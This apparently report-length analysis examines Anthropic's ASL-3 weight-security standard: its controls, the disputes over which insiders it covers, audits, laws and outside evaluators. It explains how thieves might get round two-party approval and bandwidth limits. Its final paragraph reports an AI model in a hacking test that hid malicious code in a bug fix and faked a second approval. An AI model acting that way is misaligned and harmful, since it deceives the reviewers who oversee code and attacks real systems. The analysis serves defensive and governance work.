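In its report on the standard, Anthropic listed six steps an attacker might take to steal the weights. An attacker could compromise an employee's device, tamper with a supplier's software, break into an office, attack the company's cloud systems, or try to extend limited access they already had. They would then have to get the data out. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to make these steps harder.

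Under two-party control, any employee who needs access to the model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who steals one employee's password therefore still lacks the key and the approval. Allowlisting lets company devices run only approved programs, which blocks the simpler kinds of malware. Changes to code in sensitive areas need cryptographic signatures and sometimes extra reviews. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers don't slow down much.

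Several of these controls resemble items listed in the 2023 policy, including multi-party approval, restrictions on what software can run, and honeypots. Anthropic had removed the list from its policy but still did much of what was on it.

Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security or closely related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected. In May 2024 it had estimated that around 8% worked on "security-adjacent areas" and predicted growth. The fall doesn't show that security had become weaker, because the company may have counted differently in the two years, and a smaller share of a much larger workforce can still be more people.

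### Limits on outbound traffic

Anthropic considered most of its controls standard practice at security-conscious companies, but described one, its "egress bandwidth controls", as more experimental. These limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are kept. Because the weights are large, copying them at a limited speed takes a long time, and Anthropic can block the transfer if it notices unusual traffic before the copy is complete.

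The time it takes to steal a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic didn't publish its limits on that rate or the size of its models, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief might be able to shrink the file to a quarter of that size by rounding the numbers in it, leaving a slightly worse but still useful model.

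| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy the shrunken file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18½ days | 4½ days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 6½ weeks |

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how quickly the security team reacts. Suppose the team takes a day to notice the transfer and cut it off. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, a thief copying the full file would have a little over half of it by then, but one copying the shrunken file would have finished 13 hours before the cutoff. To prevent a full copy of the shrunken file, the company would have to set the limit below about 46 megabits per second or react faster.

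A limit this low is feasible for a service that mostly sends out text. If customers receive a million tokens per second at four bytes each, their traffic uses 32 megabits per second. That leaves about 14 megabits per second for a thief, who would need more than three days to copy even the shrunken file. Other traffic is harder to limit. A developer that serves its models from many data centres has to send complete copies of the weights to them, and a thief may be able to use any exception it makes for those transfers. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it has to cover all network routes out combined, because a thief who finds ten routes with separate limits can copy the file ten times as fast.

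Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected that "over time" even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. That wording implies that the limits weren't yet strict enough for this in May 2025. Setting them had already helped the company detect attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

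In the report, Anthropic was more cautious about security than about misuse. It ended the chapter on misuse by saying it believed its measures met the deployment standard. It ended the chapter on security with a table matching its measures to the criteria and a list of planned improvements, including reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It didn't explicitly say that its measures met the security standard, and it said it wasn't claiming total assurance. The declaration that the security standard was met therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's release of Opus 4 under it.

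### An objection to the timing

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He welcomed the protections and thought most other developers had worse policies, but he doubted the revision was minor. He guessed that anyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface would count as having access to a system that processes them, and that such people could make up a large share of Anthropic's technical staff.

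Greenblatt also questioned whether Anthropic could stop the attackers who remained in scope. Criminal hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences can't stop the employee, he asked, how can they stop a gang that controls the employee's computer? The two cases aren't quite the same, because the employee has the physical key and knows which colleague will approve a request without asking many questions, and the gang may have neither advantage. Two-party control is meant to exploit this difference. Still, a gang that waits on the employee's computer until he opens an approved session can do much of what he can, so Anthropic can't be highly protected against criminals if the employee's access is poorly defended.

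He pointed out another drawback of the change. A simple way for security-minded employees to test their company's defences is to ask themselves how they would steal the weights. An engineer who could think of an easy way had grounds under the old footnote to complain that the company wasn't meeting its standard, but the company can now answer that people like her are out of scope.

Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its own policy before it changed the footnote. Anthropic had no obvious reason to lower the standard a week before the release if its security already met the old one when the company found that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. If its security met only the new standard, Anthropic may have been out of compliance until 14 May.

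Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic could have complied throughout. It might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or it might have deleted every copy of the weights outside a secure store until the new one took effect. A late security review might have found a weakness that the company covered with a temporary fix. Or Anthropic might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, and so made one of the most important decisions under its policy in the last eight days before the release. Greenblatt hoped this wasn't the explanation, and thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its testing until the standard was lower.

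According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stolen weights contribute little to the dangers for which ASL-3 is required. He disagreed, mainly because the same standard has to protect every later model up to the next threshold. This objection concerns whether the standard is high enough, and it applies regardless of when Anthropic changed it. He didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a great danger in itself. He was more bothered that outsiders couldn't tell which of these explanations was true.

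The timing is suspicious, but it's weak evidence of a breach. A company about to apply a standard for the first time will read it more closely and will probably find wording it wants to fix, whether or not it has broken the rule. But Anthropic could have done that reading months earlier, because it had planned to use ASL-3 for this model ever since it launched the previous one.

### Weights in other companies' data centres

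Later in 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Oliver Habryka questioned whether the company met even the revised standard. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that model weights are at most as safe as the computers that hold them, and that many of those computers belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude.

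Habryka's argument starts from the list of attackers in scope, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's partners. Claude is available in many cloud regions, from which Habryka inferred that the weights sit in many ordinary data centres without unusual precautions. A senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order a team to take them. The team could alter access logs, or route a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice, and work on that machine undisturbed. According to Habryka, a competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine can read the weights out of its memory without much difficulty. He cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to do to prevent this, and took it as a sign that they weren't doing it yet.

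Anthropic's standard also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new kinds of attack. Habryka concluded that the cloud companies weren't among them, because their staff wouldn't need a new kind of attack to reach machines the companies already own. And if Amazon and Google were included, so many other organisations would qualify that the total would exceed ten.

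He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and, in his view, didn't have it. The standard covers such teams in general, including those that would probably never attempt a theft. He didn't claim that such a theft was likely or call Anthropic reckless. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of the theft at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

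Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the 14 May update addressed the concern, and added a few comments off the record.

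These two replies support different conclusions. If the protections work against a cloud company's own staff, Anthropic can answer Habryka without the footnote. If Anthropic relies on the footnote, it may be applying ASL-3 everywhere, as Clinton wrote, but the weights could still be open to the people Habryka has in mind, because ASL-3 doesn't cover them.

Another participant in the discussion disputed the technical claim. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee can read customers' data, whatever their privileges, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. NCC Group's review is better evidence about ordinary employees than either side's intuition, but it is weaker evidence about Habryka's scenario, in which Amazon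 itself decides to get around the protections it built.

### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky also replied that the May footnote put the scenario out of scope. This is correct only if the staff of a cloud company are "insiders" of Anthropic. Karnofsky thought they could be, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to guard against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted.

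Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and everyone outside Anthropic had taken "insiders" to mean the company's own employees or, at most, its contractors. He also thought the broad definition had absurd results. Under it, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a rival company, and if he kept a copy, he would count as a sophisticated insider, so the theft would fall outside the standard. By his estimate, the broad definition would exclude 2,000–3,000 people from the standard, while the people he asked had expected 50–100.

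The text of the policy favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and a separate criterion for partners requires Anthropic to document how models in their data centres meet the same standard. The ASL-3 report gives Karnofsky a little support, since Anthropic required its partners to have "insider threat protections" of their own. That suggests Anthropic saw some people at a partner as a kind of insider, but it also shows that Anthropic expected its partners to guard against them.

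Karnofsky then explained that he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with *authorised* access to the weights. He didn't know why the footnote referred to access to systems that process weights, and he had asked around without finding out. On his understanding, fewer people counted as sophisticated insiders at the cloud companies than at Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that his original argument then applied again. A data centre manager can get to the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights, so he isn't a sophisticated insider on Karnofsky's definition, and the standard has to protect against him. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident.

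So the footnote can exclude the cloud companies' staff only if Anthropic reads it broadly, but the person who defended that exclusion had a narrower reading in mind. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He also thought the scenario added little to the danger he cared about at this level of capability, terrorists working alone or in small groups. Habryka accepted this as a reasonable priority but didn't think anyone would learn of it from the policy.

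### Two readings of the same standard

In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy, Karnofsky revealed that its staff hadn't agreed on what ASL-3 security meant either. Some thought they were aiming to stop even highly technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Others thought the standard didn't require protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considered the strict reading ambitious but not reasonably achievable. He thought Anthropic could achieve the lenient one, but that it wasn't very ambitious.

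He had a stake in the matter, since he had argued for about a year that Anthropic should replace the policy, and confusion about its goals helped his case. But he had also worked full-time on the policy since January 2025 and took some responsibility for its faults. He also admitted that staff disagreed about what the standard required while they were working to meet it, which doesn't flatter the company.

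The standard had an effect despite the confusion. Karnofsky credited it with a concerted company-wide effort, more capacity for security work, and in particular the limits on outbound traffic, which he thought were a fairly good bet. But he worried that the focus on model weights had drawn attention away from duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

Anthropic almost certainly hadn't met the standard on the strict reading when it released Opus 4. Karnofsky thought the goal was unrealistic in the time available, and the company still listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" as something it would continue improving. The strict reading was the more natural one before 14 May, because the text excluded only insiders who worked for a state. Anthropic could have replied that it had promised high protection against "most" attackers, not against every employee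 with access. It no longer needed that argument after 14 May, because the new footnote made the lenient reading official. Whether the company was ever in breach therefore depends on when it concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, and its report on the standard doesn't give that date.

Karnofsky believed that Anthropic "probably" met the standard on the lenient reading, and would have met it even without the limits on outbound traffic. This makes the declaration more credible, but it also means that Anthropic could have made it without its most distinctive control. His judgement doesn't settle whether the standard covers the cloud companies' staff. If they don't count as insiders, they are in scope even on the lenient reading, and Anthropic met the standard only if the cloud companies' defences can stop the staff who run them.

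## Who checks a security declaration

Outsiders couldn't settle whether Anthropic's standard covered its cloud providers' staff, or whether the company broke its policy before it changed the insider footnote on 14 May 2025. Anyone with access to the company's records could probably answer the second question quickly by looking up when the executives concluded that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3. Employees, accountants, regulators and, since October 2026, a team of outside researchers based at Anthropic all check parts of a developer's safety work, but they do very little to test whether someone could steal the weights.

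### Checks inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met a standard, so the employees best placed to catch a mistake work for the people who may have made it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic asked internal teams for feedback on each Safeguards Report and gave some employees a copy with few redactions. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted one. These employees know things an auditor would take weeks to discover, such as which exceptions to the access rules their colleagues rely on.

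In October 2024, Anthropic also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee and periodically review its security programmes. It had set one up by March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Such a council can make sure someone senior hears about an unfinished security control, but it is sponsored by Anthropic's leaders, who also want to release the next model.

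Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously. Under version 2.2, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had helped approve the standard, though Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Under version 3.4, the reports also go to at least one other executive who doesn't report to the officer, and Anthropic must update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public, so outsiders can't infer from its silence that nobody has complained.

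Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. That would suit the engineer in Greenblatt's example, who may not know whether the standard covers people like her.

Anthropic has found and published some of its own failures. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. All of them concerned model testing rather than security.

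A more serious lapse went unnoticed for eleven months. In May 2025, Anthropic declared that its protections against misuse, including filters that block help with biological weapons, met the ASL-3 deployment standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters didn't run on conversations with outside contractors until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's disclosure on ai.rud.is, puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have caught, so nothing reached the reviewers. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

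Although the lapse was unrelated to weight theft, a weight-security control could fail in the same way. For example, an engineer might exempt one network route from the limit on outbound traffic and forget to remove the exemption. If the exemption also switched off the alarm, the security team would have no reason to investigate.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "develop plans" to audit its security. Anthropic expected the audits to include an independent check of its threat modelling, tests on a sample of its controls, and regular break-in attempts by outside experts recognised in hacking competitions. This would have been a serious examination, but Anthropic only had to report the findings to management, and it set no date for the first audit. Version 3.4 doesn't repeat the requirement to develop audit plans.

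Many technology companies already pay for outside security audits because their business customers ask for them. The best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers describe the system and claim that its controls are good enough to keep the company's promises to customers. The accountant then gives an opinion on that claim, so the report is an attestation in the narrow sense. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

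ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and justifies leaving out any control the standard lists. It must also keep reviewing how well all this works. A certification body audits the company, returns for shorter visits in the following years, and reassesses the whole system after three years.

Suppose an accountant tests the rule that two people must approve any access to the model weights. He gets a list of the year's requests, picks 25, and looks for a second approval on each. If he finds them all, he reports that the control worked. He doesn't have to ask whether a gang that controls an engineer's laptop could wait for an approved session and then copy the weights. An ISO auditor might come a little closer to that question, because he checks how the company assesses its risks. But the company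 decides which attackers to plan for and how much risk to accept.

The company also chooses which systems the audit covers. Customers mostly care about their own data, so an audit can cover the service they use and leave out the research cluster where engineers train the next model.

In version 2.2, Anthropic gave SOC 2 as an example of outside validation for ASL-2, its baseline standard, which only has to stop most opportunistic attackers. A clean SOC 2 report therefore can't show on its own that a company has reached ASL-3. It is decent evidence that routine controls work, which is useful because attackers often exploit routine failures.

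### What a clean result can rule out

Auditors test samples because they can't check every instance of a control. Suppose a company has thousands of server settings that should all be secure, and 2% of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 25 at random has only about a 40% chance of finding a fault, because the chance that all 25 are fine is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The auditor would need to check 149 settings for a 95% chance of finding one.

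Similar arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which experts try to break in with the company's permission. Suppose five teams independently try to steal the weights and all fail. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in 20. So at 95% confidence, five failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 45% per attempt, though they don't show that such a high rate is likely.

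| Tests in a row with no fault or break-in | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company can easily check 299 server settings, but nobody is going to commission 299 serious attempts to steal a model. Five similar attempts may also provide less evidence than five different ones, since teams that all begin with the same phishing email have really tested one route. But a good red team can explain how far it got and what stopped it, which is much more informative than a count of failed attempts. Outsiders miss that explanation if a company publishes only the count.

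Random sampling is also a poor way to find the single gap that a thief needs. If one of 2,000 network routes has no limit on outbound traffic, 149 random picks have about a 7% chance of including it. A thief who is already inside the network will look for that route. An auditor can also look for it by testing the riskiest items first, but he needs a complete list of them. An auditor who sampled only ordinary customers' conversations with Claude in 2025 could have found the filters working every time and missed the contractors.

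### Outside review under version 3.4

Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the executives approved the Risk Report and promptly informed the board without learning whether the weights are secure. Anthropic isn't required to publish the result.

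Such a review can still be useful. Version 2.2 contained the same promise, and a reviewer could have checked the order of events in May 2025, which Greenblatt wanted to know.

Anthropic also wants outsiders to review the substance of its Risk Reports, and calls this an experiment. In a full review, the outsider sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The outsider then comments publicly on the reasoning, the evidence and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. This is a much better check, but it's compulsory only if the report meets two conditions:

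- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- Its public version leaves out so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model doesn't meet the first condition for a compulsory review unless it can also automate AI research, so Anthropic could redact its whole account of the model's weight security without triggering one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review, as it has been able to do since April 2026, but it can choose a private one.

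The first condition also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models the company had on 15 July 2026. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under the policy, her reading doesn't make a review compulsory unless Anthropic agrees with it. METR reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation.

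The second condition is easier to trigger, since the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted. They might have to weigh redactions like those in the August 2026 report, where, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect the weights and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. Readers can therefore tell that most of these controls have some limitation, but not which ones or how serious the limitations are.

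Even a compulsory review may come too late to affect a decision. After its executives approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the Trust. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of that and asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the board sees the report, and says it may require this later.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who do the work or their superiors. Those people also can't be related to anyone at the company or live with them. Anthropic should avoid teams that depend entirely on it and similar developers for their income and reputation.

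Other developers also keep the decision inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's security controls for its "High" capability level include regular validation by outside auditors, which is a firmer commitment than a promise to develop plans. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels and leaves approval to the company's governance bodies. RAND's levels would be easier to audit against than "highly protected" because each comes with a list of measures. Neither framework requires outside approval to release a model.

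### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act doesn't define "adequate". One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign it are expected to state which attackers they intend to stop. They also report to the EU's AI Office, which therefore sees more than the public does.

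The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That same month, the Commission sent requests for information about security practices. These requests are a real check because a developer that gives false answers risks a fine, but they don't test how well the developer protects its weights.

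California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights and use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The provision most relevant to security declarations bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Carnahan and Phelps listed suitable penalties among the conditions for relying on a seller's word. SB 53 provides a penalty, although $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The law doesn't apply to Anthropic's May 2025 declaration, which was made before it took effect.

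A company can also publish different documents for different purposes. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin criticizes the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he's right, a false claim to have met a standard in the stricter policy might not count as a false claim about the framework the law covers. SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to such a claim.

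Two other California bills deal with auditors. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would require developers to have the security of their model weights audited.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 and relies mainly on published frameworks and prompt incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. How much those audits reveal about weight security will depend on their criteria. If the criteria come from the developer's own framework, an auditor who examines ASL-3 will have to accept that sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

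| Law | In force | Main check on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published description of security; penalties for false statements |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audit |

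The state laws may not last in their present form. Calvin also complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside researchers with much the same access as employees. He now wants the law to require every frontier developer to do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement that includes independent evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep this pledge by hiring a team that tests its models for dangerous abilities but never examines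 how it stores the weights.

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. On 15 October, it announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

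METR explained in an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had only tried out informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others and had no formal arrangements for access. When METR (2025) later reviewed a pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Reviewers gained access before they gained the right to publish. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR also said the evaluation wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. As late as October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no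 redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

The first major result of the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have to trust METR on much of the detail, but they can use the table to see where.

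METR hasn't tested weight security in any of this work. The reviews it lists on its site mostly concern sabotage, misaligned models and automated research. The closest it came to testing weight security was in early 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Given how much one person found in that time, a similar attack on the controls around the weights would probably be worthwhile too.

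Anthropic's published terms put three subjects off limits to METR, and weight security isn't one of them. But METR specialises in what AI models can do, and breaking into a well-defended network is a different skill. Anthropic's other evaluators aren't obvious candidates either. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the work planned by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. The adversarial testing could include attempts to steal the weights, but none of these tasks is specifically about protecting them.

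Six people also can't read everything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

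That invitation complicates METR's independence. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free access to models and couldn't do the work it's known for without that access. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI has also promised to host embedded evaluators, and if several developers do so, METR will depend less on any one of them. METR has disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and publicised the redactions, which suggests that its dependence hasn't made it timid so far.

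### Secrecy and confidential audits

Developers can't publish everything about their security without helping thieves. The six redacted caveats in Anthropic's August report may well be a list of weak points, and it would be reckless to publish them before the company fixes the problems.

This is an argument against telling the public, but a company could still let an auditor examine the controls in confidence and publish only a conclusion. SOC 2 already works roughly this way. The detailed report goes to a restricted group of readers, and a company can commission a shorter public version, called SOC 3.

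A useful public statement about weight security would name the auditor, the date, the attackers considered and the systems covered, including partners' data centres. It would also say how many items the auditor sampled and how many independent break-in attempts took place, so that readers could judge how much a clean result rules out. Publishing these details would help a thief little, and the auditor could leave out descriptions of failed controls, which would help far more.

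An unfavourable conclusion is harder to handle, because thieves could learn from it that the weights are vulnerable, even if it doesn't explain how. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often give the maker a fixed period to repair it before they publish. An auditor could do the same with a developer. If permission to train or release a model depended on the audit, the developer would have to hold off on doing so during that period. Otherwise it could release the model before outsiders knew that anything was wrong.

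Audits also create some risk. The auditor learns the company's weaknesses, and a thief might find it easier to steal that information from the auditor than from the developer. The developer can reduce this risk by making the auditor work on its premises and leave the records there. METR's researchers already use Anthropic's hardware. Giving a few more vetted people access to sensitive information seems worthwhile to find out whether thousands of others can reach the weights.

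Developers keep secrets from competitors as well as thieves. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is also legitimate and may serve safety, but it protects the company's commercial position too. Reuters reports that this kind of information has been a sticking point between evaluators and AI companies. A weight-security audit should cause fewer disputes, because the auditor needs to know who can access the model's weights and how fast data can leave the network, and can do most of the work without learning how the company trained the model.

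## Whether protection against some attackers is presented as enough

Anthropic never promised that ASL-3 would stop the attackers with the most resources, so the public would learn little about protection against them even from a flawless audit. The company had a serious argument for leaving these attackers out, but the argument was strongest for Claude Opus 4, the first model that ASL-3 protected, and it gets weaker as models improve.

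### The case for stopping only non-state thieves

A model that can guide a science graduate through a weapons project helps the graduate far more than it helps a state that already has specialists and laboratories. Anthropic built this difference into the two weapons thresholds in version 2.2 of its policy. For the lower threshold, it asked how much further people with funding and up to a year, but no relevant expertise, could get with the model than with the online resources of 2023. For the higher threshold, it asked whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. A model between the two thresholds is dangerous when amateurs use it but doesn't help a state much.

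Anthropic also worried that a model over the lower threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. A state that can already make these weapons would not add to that number by stealing the model.

Anthropic gave another reason in its log of policy changes when it excluded more insiders in May 2025. The weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. People who want a restricted model do look for easier ways to get access than stealing the weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a platform to get a key to several Anthropic models. They had access to one of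 them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks but did not get access to the weights.

Stronger security also has drawbacks. Anthropic expects it may eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. That would slow down everyone who works with the models, and a company that isolates its weights too early has less to spend on misuse filters.

This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals and terrorists together have a 2% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and such a theft would add 100 units of expected harm. States have a 10% chance, but a theft by a state would add only 1 unit, because states could do most of the harm without the weights. The expected harm is then 2 units from criminals and terrorists and 0.1 from states. Shutting out every state would be enormously expensive and would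 remove less than 5% of the total expected harm.

### What has to be true

Protecting against some attackers is enough only if Anthropic has correctly measured what the model can do, few attackers are highly capable, states keep stolen weights to themselves, and those weights don't become more dangerous later.

Anthropic left out states that target the company, based on a prediction that further testing "should confirm" that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. After follow-up testing of Opus 4, Anthropic determined that the model didn't need ASL-4 protection, although it couldn't say whether the model was over the lower threshold. These findings are consistent, because a model can be clearly below the higher threshold even when it's unclear whether it has passed the lower one.

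This kind of confidence shrinks as models approach the higher threshold. By August 2026, ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also concludes that the Risk Report didn't adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but an exclusion that depends on test results needs stronger support.

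The number of capable attackers can also grow beyond the ten or so non-state groups that Anthropic left out in version 2.2. Those groups can develop new attacks using zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, and AI models may now give ordinary criminals some of the same skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, according to ai.rud.is, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Two-person approval, one of Anthropic's main protections for its weights, fails similarly if a thief controls both people's accounts.

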